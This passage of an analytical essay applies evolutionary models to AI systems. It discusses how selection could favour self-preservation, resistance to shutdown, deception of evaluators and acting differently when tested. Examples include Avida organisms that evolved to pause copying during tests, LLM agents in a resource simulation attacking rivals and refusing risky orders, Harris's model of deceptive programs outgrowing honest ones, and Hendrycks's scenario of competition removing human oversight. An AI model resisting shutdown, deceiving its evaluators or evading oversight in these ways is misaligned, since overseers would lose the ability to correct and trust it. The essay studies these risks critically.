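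Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes are also easier to evolve than knowledge. A mutation can slightly increase an agent's taste for steak, and selection can act on that change. It is much harder for mutations to produce an agent born knowing what nutrients do, or that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 percent chance of leading to a birth.

The same argument applies to staying in operation. If agents underestimate how much a shutdown reduces their number of descendants, selection would favour an inherited dislike of shutdown. If they estimate this correctly, the dislike would have no benefit and could lead them to protect themselves too much. The strength of the drive therefore depends on agents' mistakes as well as on the value of survival.

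### How much should an agent spend on survival?

A drive to persist also has costs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an agent inherits a tendency to spend a share *s* of its resources on survival, for instance on making backups, and spends the rest on copying itself. Its net growth rate per day is

g(s) = 0.10(1 − s) − 0.08/(1 + ks)

The first term is the copying rate and the second is the loss rate, as in the birth-death process. The number *k* measures how effective the spending is. An agent that spends nothing grows at 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 per day.

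To see whether a little spending helps, we take the derivative at *s* = 0, which is −0.10 + 0.08*k*. This is positive only if *k* is greater than 1.25. Below that value, each unit spent on survival costs more copies than it saves, and selection favours agents that do nothing to protect themselves. Above it, we can set the derivative to zero for any *s* and solve for the best share:

s* = (√(0.8k) − 1)/k

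| Effectiveness of spending, *k* | Best share to spend | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.077 |

The best share to devote to protection never exceeds 20 percent. When protection is very effective, a small amount is enough, and agents do better by using the rest to make copies.

When *k* is 3, selection for this spending is slow. The best type grows about 0.01 per day faster than one that spends nothing, so it would take about 15 months to go from 1 percent of the population to half.

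These results assume plenty of room. If copying slows as machines fill up, the winner is the type with the highest ratio of copying to loss, as in the model of two competing viruses. With *k* at 3, the ratio is highest when an agent spends a third of its resources on survival, nearly twice the best share in an empty network. The same ratio determines whether a lineage with one founder survives, so a single escaped copy would also do best by spending a third of its resources this way.

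The calculation is the same whether *s* is a number in a settings file or the result of a preference, but the two cases may differ when conditions change. If a new security system reduces *k* from 3 to 1, a program with *s* fixed at 18 percent grows at 0.014 per day, below the 0.020 it would achieve without spending on survival. An agent that wanted copies and understood the change would stop spending on survival. One that had inherited a preference for survival itself might continue, even though this reduced its fitness.

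### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

The best-known case of apparent self-protection in digital organisms comes from Avida. Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how he paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

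Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that he had given organisms the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms had evolved so that they randomly performed or skipped the tasks that earned them extra processor time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

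The case shows that selection can make organisms behave differently in a test than in normal operation, even if no one designed the difference. The test was part of the selection process because it removed fast copiers only if they copied quickly during the test. An organism that stopped copying itself when it received the test inputs therefore left more descendants than an equally fast one that didn't.

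The organisms' behavior does not show that they wanted to survive or understood that a test could lead to their deletion. A simple conditional response to certain inputs would be enough to produce it, much like the early stopping that evolved in the Z80 programs. When Ofria changed the inputs, organisms that depended on the old inputs lost their protection, and other variants spread instead. To show that an organism had a drive, a researcher would have to put it in a situation its lineage had not encountered and see whether it found a new way to avoid deletion.

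### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro proposed that a drive to persist could arise without selection for survival. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence. The general claim that many different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

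Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If we assign the agent a goal by giving each of the ten outcomes a random value from the same continuous distribution, shutdown has a one in ten chance of leading to the best outcome, so the agent would choose to stay on under nine in ten such goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

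These results depend on how we count goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and an agent whose goal is to stop when asked would not resist shutdown merely because most other goals favour staying on. The proofs also concern agents that choose optimally, and trained systems may not. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more options later, but not a general bias towards self-preservation.

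Instrumental reasoning and selection can also work together. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish its work lowers its loss rate, just as an inherited fear of shutdown would. If its goal is heritable, selection can then favour that goal. Samuelson and Swinkels's model implies that the better agents are at instrumental reasoning, the less they gain from an inherited drive to survive.

A test could tell the two apart by giving an agent a task that it can complete only by shutting down. An agent that valued survival only as a means would shut down, while one with an inherited preference for survival might refuse, or at least hesitate.

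### Language models in a world with limited energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of agents competing for resources. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source gave 50. An agent could share energy with others, kill them and take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. Agents died when they ran out of energy.

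The instructions explained these rules without telling the agents to survive or reproduce. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced when they had just over the required 150 units, while others built up larger reserves first.

In another experiment, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and had no source of energy. These are the percentages of trials in which agents attacked, with the original instructions and with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game:

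| Model | Original instructions | "Game" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other five models | 0% | 0% |

With the original instructions, Claude-3.5-Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami describe the overall results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but five of the eight models never attacked in this experiment. The number of trials also seems small, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to over 99 percent.

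The researchers then told single agents to collect a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone, compliance fell to 33.3 percent for four models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still complied every time.

This experiment does not clearly separate a desire to survive from a desire to finish the task. The instructions warned agents that they would "die soon" if they stepped on poison, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might have refused because it expected to die before reaching it. GPT-4o-mini also complied only half the time when the route was safe, so some of its failures were unrelated to danger.

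Selection within the simulation cannot explain these results. The attack and treasure experiments did not follow agents over generations, and in the reproduction experiment all the agents used the same language model. Masumori and Ikegami report no inherited differences that could have made some lineages spread faster than others.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behaviour to the training text. People often write about finding food, avoiding death and competing for resources, and a model that learns to predict such text may reproduce the same decision patterns. On this account, selection still has an indirect role, because it shaped the humans who wrote the text. The instructions may also encourage these patterns, because they mention death, descendants and killing, although the researchers got comparable behaviour in preliminary experiments with milder terms for attacking.

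The effect of the added sentence is harder to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its original behaviour came from a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence may have led the model to continue a different kind of story. If there were six trials per condition, the difference between five attacks and one could also be chance.

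Instrumental reasoning may also explain some of the behaviour. One agent wrote that attacking "may be the only way to survive", which treats the attack as a means to survival but does not explain why survival was a goal. In the two-agent experiment, it had no assigned task that required it to stay alive. Written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused a choice, because a model can produce a plausible explanation in the style of its training text. Training text is the best supported of the three explanations for the attacks, while either training text or instrumental reasoning could explain the refusals to cross the poison.

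Running a simulation for longer does not by itself show whether selection can produce a drive to persist and reproduce. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported in September 2026 on Emergence World, a platform on which a company follows interacting agents over weeks or months. The researchers attribute the agents' crimes partly to the agents having had time to "evolve" distinct personalities. But an agent's personality can change during its life without any selection between lineages. To tell whether selection was involved, we would need to know whether some agents left more copies and passed on their traits.

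A better test of selection would let agents pass editable notes to their offspring and would track the notes over many generations. The control could be a shadow population like Bedau and Packard's, in which chance decides which agents reproduce. If agents became more self-protective in the first population than in the control, selection would be the likely cause. If both populations changed equally, the cause would more likely be how the language model rewrites its notes.

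## What changes when programs design their own successors?

An agent that rewrites its notes before passing them on partly determines how its offspring will differ from it. Harris considers a more extreme case, in which AI programs write their successors in full. Such a successor may have little in common with its parent, whereas a copying error in Tierra or Avida usually changed one instruction.

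### A tree of programs

In Harris's model, the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree with a single program at its root. The branches from each program lead to the successors it might design. Each program belongs to one generation, and a lineage never returns to an earlier point on the tree, whereas in DNA one mutation can reverse another. Even an exact copy of a program counts as a new point.

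As before, Q<sub>nm</sub> is the probability that program *m* produces program *n*. A program's code and the computer it runs on determine which successors it proposes. People do not choose these probabilities. If some runs crash before they finish a successor, Q describes only the runs that finish, and the crashes lower the program's fitness.

People do control fitness, which here means the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants. They might allocate it according to how well the program performs some task, or according to their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. If y(t) lists the amount of every program in generation *t*, the next generation is

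y(t+1) = QF y(t)

F is a table with the programs' fitnesses along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, and Q then divides the result among the possible successors. The quasispecies model uses the same calculation, but here the list of types is infinite and no type recurs.

Harris gives an example in which each program has two possible successors and designs either with probability one half. The root program has a fitness of 1, its better successor 1.5 and its worse successor 0.5. In the next generation, fitness changes by plus or minus 0.25, and the changes keep halving, so fitness always stays between 0 and 2.

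The population starts as one unit of the root program. The first generation has half a unit of each successor, so average fitness is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. People then multiply the better successor by 1.5 and the worse one by 0.5, so their lines have 0.75 and 0.25 units in the second generation. The better successor's line now makes up 75 percent of the population, and average fitness has risen to 1.25.

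Average fitness did not change in the first step because there was only one program to select from. In this tree, a program's successors are on average exactly as fit as the program, so the transmission term of the Price equation is zero and all of the increase in average fitness comes from selection. After a third step, average fitness is 1.45 and the better successor's line makes up 90 percent of the population.

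### The lineage exponent

When programs design their successors, a program's fitness may be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two programs, X and Y. X has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, X's line makes up 71 percent of the population. Y's line overtakes it in the seventh generation, and by the twentieth, X's line makes up 7 percent.

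Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. Let Z<sub>n</sub>(s) be the total amount of all descendants, after *s* generations, of one unit of program *n*. The lineage exponent is the limit

g<sub>n</sub> = lim Z<sub>n</sub>(s)<sup>1/s</sup> as *s* goes to infinity

The lineage exponent is the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation. It is also the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. Y has a lineage exponent of 1.2, while X has an exponent of 1 because its fast growth in the first generation makes no difference in the long run.

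A descendant can never have a larger lineage exponent than its ancestor. Suppose that program *m* descends from program *n* after *k* generations, and that one unit of *n* produces *c* units of *m*. All of *m*'s later descendants are also descendants of *n*, so

Z<sub>n</sub>(s + k) ≥ c Z<sub>m</sub>(s)

Even if the constant *c* is tiny, it doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, because higher and higher roots of *c* approach 1. If *c* is one thousandth, its thousandth root is already about 0.993. The ancestor's line therefore grows at least as fast in the long run as its best descendant's line. The ancestor's exponent already includes the possibility of designing a brilliant successor, so producing one does not raise it.

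The exponent can fall, however, when a program's successor belongs to a poorer branch. In the binary tree, a program's lineage exponent equals the upper limit on the fitness of its descendants. These are the four programs in the second generation:

| Line of descent | Fitness | Share of population | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, then better | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |
| Better, then worse | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
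| Worse, then better | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| Worse, then worse | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

The root has a lineage exponent of 2, and any line with a smaller exponent eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. This will happen to the line of the second program in the table, even though that program is fitter than the root and as common as the best program. Almost the whole population will eventually descend from programs that were the better choice at every early step.

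A lineage exponent need not exist. If a lineage alternates between periods with a fitness of 1 and periods with a fitness of 2, and each period is vastly longer than all the earlier ones together, the average never converges. Harris then uses upper and lower exponents, which mark the limits between which the average keeps moving. Two lineages with equal exponents can have different fates. A lineage whose fitness in generation *t* is t/(t + 1) has an exponent of 1, but it still dies out beside a lineage whose fitness is always 1.

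The exponent is also very hard to use in a forecast. Anyone could have measured the difference in fitness between X and Y before they reproduced, but would have picked the wrong program by relying on it. To calculate their exponents, we would have needed to know what their descendants would design.

### Why fitness may fall

Suppose every program designs one successor, half as fit as itself. If average fitness starts at 1, it falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and approaches zero. People can withhold computing power from bad designs, but here they have no better design to choose. Fisher's theorem does not rule out this decline, since it guarantees rising fitness only when copying is perfect.

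Harris examines two conditions that limit the damage. One, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. Under η-preservation, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness over time will eventually be at least ηf*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness the population can reach.

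That is a weak guarantee. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs always has a fitness of 1. Suppose that half of each main program's successors continue the line, while the other half have a fitness of 0 in one generation and 0.5 in the next. When a program has a fitness of 0.5, half its successors have the same fitness and the rest have a fitness of 0. Average fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. The geometric mean of the two is 0.5, exactly the guaranteed minimum, since η is 0.5 and f* is 1.

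The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on f*, and almost the entire population eventually has fitness close to f*.

To prove this, Harris picks a threshold *a* slightly below f* but above (1 − η)f*. He puts the locked programs fitter than *a* in one group and all other programs in a second, then shows that the second group cannot grow by more than a factor of *a* per generation. A program with fitness *a* or less produces at most *a* successors. An unlocked program fitter than *a* produces more, but at least a fraction η of its successors are locked copies that join the first group, so it adds at most (1 − η)f* to the second, which is less than *a*.

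At least one locked line in the first group grows by a constant factor larger than *a*, so the first group takes over. The argument works for every threshold below f*, so average fitness converges to f*.

For example, if f* is 2 and η is 0.1, the threshold must be above 1.8. With a threshold of 1.9, a locked line with a fitness of 1.95 gains at least 2.6 percent per generation on the second group. If it starts at a millionth of that group's size, it catches up within about 530 generations. The population may therefore take a long time to reach the end state that the theorem describes.

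The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit, because (1 − η)f* is then infinite and no threshold can exceed it. A newly designed program may be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked programs accumulated so far. If 10 percent of its successors are locked copies, 1 percent are an even fitter new design and 89 percent do not work, failures can make up almost 89 percent of the population in every late generation while average fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that when fitness has no upper limit, average fitness must exceed any given level at some time, but he does not know whether it can keep returning to low levels.

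Locking does not have to end improvement. In another of his examples, the unlocked line designs programs with fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Locked copies take over the population, but newer locked copies keep replacing older ones, and average fitness approaches 1.

A company that kept frozen versions of its old AI systems would have something like a locked copy, but the theorem also requires that copy's fitness to stay constant. In Tierra, the 45-instruction parasite lost its advantage when resistant hosts evolved, even though its code hadn't changed. If people give AI systems harder tasks each year, an old version will lose fitness in the same way, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

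### From fitness to usefulness

Even when fitness converges on its maximum, the resulting programs may not be useful to people. Harris treats a program's usefulness as a random quantity whose average depends on its fitness. If that average varies continuously with fitness and has finite limits, the expected usefulness of the population converges on the average for programs of maximum fitness. That average may be high or low, depending on what people chose to reward.

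The finite limits are important. If a program with a fitness of zero does a million units of harm, the expected harm shrinks towards zero as such programs become rarer. But if one such program could cause unlimited harm, a share of one in a billion would make the expected outcome catastrophic, even in an almost perfectly adapted population.

### Does selection reward deception?

To study deception, Harris describes each program by its capability *c* and its strategy *d* for deceiving evaluators. Both add to the computing power it receives:

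f = f<sub>C</sub>(c) + f<sub>D</sub>(d)

He also assumes that programs design the two features independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, the averages of f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>D</sub> then both converge on their highest reachable values.

Because capability and deception are independent, some program can combine the highest reachable level of each, so f* is the sum of the two maximums. Average fitness converges on that sum. Since neither average capability nor average deception can exceed its own maximum, both must converge on their maximums.

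For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. The most capable honest programs have a fitness of 10, and equally capable deceivers have 12. If all successors resemble their parents, the deceivers will grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 25 generations.

If we multiplied the two contributions instead of adding them, the fittest program would still be the one with the most of both, because deception would still increase fitness at every level of capability. Inspections could change that. Suppose that inspectors catch a deceiver with probability *p* in each generation and give its descendants nothing. Its expected fitness is then 12(1 − p), which is less than the honest program's 10 if *p* is above one sixth. Catching one deceiver in five would therefore reverse the direction of selection, but only if deceivers did not evolve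 to avoid the inspectors.

The assumption that capability and deception are independent is stronger. If deception uses up effort or memory, each unit of fitness gained from it may reduce the fitness gained from capability. When that loss is more than one unit, selection favours honest programs. When the loss is half a unit, the best deceivers have 9 units from capability and 2 from deception. Their total of 11 exceeds the honest programs' 10, so they replace them, and the population becomes less capable as well as more deceptive. Capability might also help a program deceive, in which case deception would probably spread later but further.

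Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population in which doing well on a test and doing good are correlated. Each AI model in the simulation has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and a signal that an alignment test picks up. A deceptive belief has a negative value and a positive signal. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation. If ρ is the correlation between value and signal, the expected fraction of deceptive beliefs before selection is

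1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The fraction of deceptive beliefs is 25 percent when ρ is 0, about 10 percent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. In the simplest simulations, selection raised the fraction to about 35 percent when ρ was 0, while no deceptive beliefs remained with a perfect test. The final test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told how good the test was.

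In those runs, offspring were exact copies of their parents, so selection could only choose among existing beliefs. Eicher then drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster, and let some of a model's beliefs change at random in each generation. Under strong selection, these mutations raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

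Eicher also tried several remedies. When evaluators became better at detecting true value, the fraction of deceptive beliefs fell by about 4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. On its own, replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. When the simulation combined both remedies with mutation, deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 points, true value rose, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test any two of the three together, so it is unclear which combination produced the improvement.

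These simulations support part of Harris's conclusion without his assumption of independence. Selection can favour deceptive beliefs even when the test is informative, though this effect weakens as the correlation rises. The simulations do not test his full model, because mutations were random draws and no AI model designed its successor. Eicher chose the correlations and mutation rates rather than estimating them from real AI systems.

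Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a computing task, so that programs gain nothing by deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the measure. Avida's organisms did this with Ofria's automated test.

### What the model leaves out

A program in Harris's model needs no drive to reproduce. People assign its fitness, so a program indifferent to being copied can take over if they like its work. Wanting more descendants would help a program only if it led the program to earn higher fitness or design better successors. The model has no drive to persist either, since every program lasts for one generation and continues only through its successors.

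The programs also cannot communicate, form coalitions or adopt strategies towards other lineages. Their design probabilities are fixed, so a program cannot design more careful successors if evaluators become suspicious. The model has no rule for changing a program's fitness if people discover that it has deceived them. Harris lists these omissions himself. He defines the variation kernel but does not measure it.

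He also leaves out recombination. Each program has a single parent, so it cannot combine code from two lineages. Eicher counts reusing data and transferring architectures among the ordinary ways AI systems inherit from one another. With such mixing, the programs would no longer form a tree. A dying lineage could pass a useful component to a successful rival, and we could not assign the result to one ancestor when calculating lineage exponents.

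### Machines that make machines

In an economy, many competing firms would decide which programs receive resources. Ely and Szentes ask in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) whether market prices would stop machines that copy themselves too much. In their model, each machine is a unit of hardware whose software contains a number *h*. It first makes up to *h* copies of itself, then uses its remaining output to make goods for people. Firms cannot change *h*, but they choose how much electricity each machine gets.

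The production process uses up one unit of hardware per machine, so each machine has to make one copy to keep the population steady. Suppose that H machines with E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, and that 100 units of electricity are available. People get the most goods from 100 machines. These produce 200 units, of which 100 are replacement machines and 100 are goods. If the machines made only copies, their number would level off at 300, and all 300 units of their output would be replacements.

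Now suppose a software error creates a few rogue machines that make 1.01 copies each. Whether they spread depends on what buyers know. If buyers can read *h* exactly, rogue machines can have a separate price. If that price is zero, their copies are worthless, and a firm would lose money by running a machine that spends output on making them, so it leaves the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable under these conditions. But they also find an equilibrium in which all machines have the same price and rogue machines spread, so transparency alone does not guarantee the efficient outcome.

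If buyers know nothing about *h*, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. The rogue machines grow by 1 percent per round relative to the others, so the efficient outcome is unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines.

Ely and Szentes consider the intermediate case the most realistic. Buyers see how many copies a machine's producer made, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. An efficient producer makes one copy, so its signal is always between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Suppose that firms destroy any machine with a signal outside this range. If G(x) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, the rogue machines grow by a factor of

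h × G(1 + a − h)

per round. The next table shows this growth for two kinds of error when *a* is 0.1. In the first, the probability falls in a straight line from its highest point at zero to nothing at either limit. In the second, all errors within the limits are equally likely.

| Copies made per round, *h* | Detected, if large errors are rarer | Growth per round | Detected, if all errors are equally likely | Growth per round |
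|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 | 25% | 0.79 |

With the first kind of error, the market eliminates machines that make 5 percent too many copies but not those that make 1 percent too many. When the excess is small, halving it halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. A small enough excess therefore always gives a net reproductive advantage, however accurate the signal is. Ely and Szentes conclude that without perfect transparency, the only stable equilibrium has no goods for people.

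Their proof assumes that the probability density of the error is continuous, including at its limits. The second kind of error breaks this assumption because its density drops suddenly to zero. With this error, neither rogue type grows in the table. So the claim that the slightest lack of transparency is disastrous depends on the shape of the error's distribution as well as the error's size.

The prices also depend on a single signal from each machine's producer. A buyer with records of 100 generations could average them, which would reduce the typical error of the first kind from about 0.04 to 0.004. An excess of 0.01 would then be much easier to detect. Ofria's final solution in Avida similarly tracked copying rates along each lineage. Rogue machines would take about 140 rounds to double relative to the efficient ones at a growth rate of 0.5 percent per round. Ely and Szentes compare equilibria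 and do not calculate the path between them, so their model gives no date by which people would have to respond.

Unlike Harris, they include an inherited tendency to reproduce, *h*. But *h* is a fixed quota rather than a preference, and machines copy their software instead of redesigning it.

### Lineages as players

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) adds the strategic choice that both of these models lack. Game theory normally takes the list of players as given. In Vallier's "games with endogenous players", players also decide how many copies of themselves or their agents to run. Each player is a lineage that persists while its individual agents come and go. It has a utility function and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and money. An external selection process shifts resources towards lineages that earn a higher return on computing power.

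For example, suppose a lineage has 120 units each of computing power and memory and can run three types of agent. A planner uses 2 units of computing power and 1 of memory, a searcher uses 1 and 2, and each returns 3. A generalist uses 2 of each and returns 3.5. The best choice is 40 planners and 40 searchers, which return 240, while 60 generalists return only 210. Vallier states that the number of types in the best mix is usually no larger than the number of limits that bind, which here are the two limits on computing power and memory.

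Vallier also claims that average fitness can only rise under selection, provided that lineages affect one another weakly enough. The two models assume different amounts of variation, which explains the apparent contradiction with Harris. Vallier takes as an axiom that innovation is rare, so selection has time to sort the existing types before new ones appear. In Harris's model, every generation consists of new designs, and bad ones can arrive faster than selection removes them.

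Vallier gives a stability condition for systems with several interacting levels, such as agents and the institutions that govern them. The condition limits the feedback between levels. Suppose a one-unit change among the agents causes a change of 0.5 among the institutions, and each unit of change among the institutions causes 1.5 among the agents. The original change comes back as 0.75, so it fades. If the 0.5 were 0.8, the change would come back as 1.2 and grow.

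In a further theorem, which he calls alignment impossibility, Vallier argues that systems can escape from any stable state if they can change their goals, the rules of selection or the means of replication without restriction. He concludes that keeping them aligned requires limits on what they can modify. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, makes the more general point that safety shown for single agents need not hold for a population that reproduces.

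Vallier's paper also shows that if voters can create more voters, no voting system can both meet standard conditions of fairness and be immune to players who copy themselves to gain votes.

Vallier reports that a proof-checking program has verified two of his seven main laws fully and the other five assuming certain standard mathematical results. This is evidence that the laws follow from his axioms. To apply them to AI, researchers would still have to measure how often lineages produce new types and how strongly they affect one another's returns.

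## Does AI development meet the conditions for natural selection?

The models of self-designing programs and self-copying machines start with a population on which selection acts. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that ordinary AI development is creating such a population, because companies and governments compete to use the most effective systems. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

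Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since a spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work might count as selfish.

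### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks adopts Lewontin's conditions, so he has to show that AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they spread. He expects many agents rather than a single dominant one, because an army, a company and a private user will each adapt an agent to their own purposes. The agents will also have different rules, since one company might tell its agent not to break the law while a less responsible one might tell its agent not to get caught.

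Hendrycks calls heredity "retention". Engineers copy a model and modify it, or use one model to produce training data for the next. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. As Hendrycks says, any resemblance between successive versions is enough to meet the condition, but the strength of the resemblance determines how much selection can achieve. In the animal breeders' equation, R = h²S, the response to selection (R) is heritability (h²) times the selection differential (S), so the same selection has a tenth of the effect if h² is 0.05 rather than 0.5.

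Systems also spread at different rates. People install the ones they like, and rival companies copy them, as they copied TikTok's short clips. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful.

Hendrycks argues that under these conditions, competition could lead humans to lose control. In his scenario, companies hand decisions to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than people. After the agents go months without a mistake, companies remove the human overseers to save money, and those that refuse lose to those that don't. As oversight declines, people's preferences have less effect on which agents survive. This could happen fast, because agents might modify their code thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could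 prevent the competition.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish agents will do best. An agent willing to break the law when nobody will notice has all the options of a law-abiding agent and some extra ones, so it should generally outperform it. Agents that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off should gain in the same way. Altruism can evolve between relatives or individuals who return favours, but he doubts that either mechanism would protect humans from AIs far more capable than they are.

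The argument that extra options help an agent spread works only if those options don't affect how other people treat it. A customer who knows that an agent will break the law may refuse to use it, so it gets copied less. In the economists' models of evolving preferences, a preference for fighting helped its holders spread when others could see it, because the others gave way. So whether weak constraints help an agent spread depends on who can see them and how those people respond.

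Hendrycks supports his three conditions with the Price equation, which he uses in words. He notes that the equation does not refer to genes and requires only similarity between successive generations, and he says it formally justifies each condition. He also cites Fisher's theorem for the claim that more variation speeds up adaptation. His conclusion depends on the covariance between selfishness and fitness and on the transmission term, but he gives no values for either in these passages.

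For example, the story that learners preferred but often misremembered became rarer because a fifth of its new holders reverted to the old version. Even if selection favoured a willingness to break the law and all of Lewontin's conditions held, that trait could decline in the same way if developers retrained enough of the agents that had it.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The main philosophical reply is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion.

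They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions are properties that come in degrees, such as how accurately individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations in one region of the space are paradigm cases of natural selection, and others are marginal. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but have no source of variation.

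Boudry and Friederich add dimensions that matter for technology. The table gives their comparison.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Unclear: copying errors or deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so that lineages form a tree | Also from rivals and older systems, so that lineages tangle |
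| Direction of variation | None | Engineers partly predict what a change will do |
| Direction of selection | Blind | People choose by their own criteria |

Foresight makes a process less Darwinian because the result depends less on which variants happened to leave copies. Under blind selection, a variant's qualities matter only after it exists, and each stage on the way to a complicated ability has to survive. An engineer can reject a bad change before anyone runs it, or skip the intermediate stages. Avida's populations evolved the EQU function only after many such stages, but the researchers could write a program for it directly.

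Boudry and Friederich treat the direction of selection as the most important of these dimensions. A breeder who decides which animals reproduce can change what evolves, even if mutations are random.

Being far from the paradigm does not necessarily make AI development safe, however. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages mix. But bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from other lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI could similarly find and incorporate code that helps it survive. Such borrowing can speed up adaptation, even though it makes lineages harder to trace.

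### Dogs, cats and AI models

Selective breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as natural selection in the wild does. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks shows natural selection will occur in the broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Hendrycks ignores the difference between breeding and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about the theory, but think the difference determines which traits we should expect.

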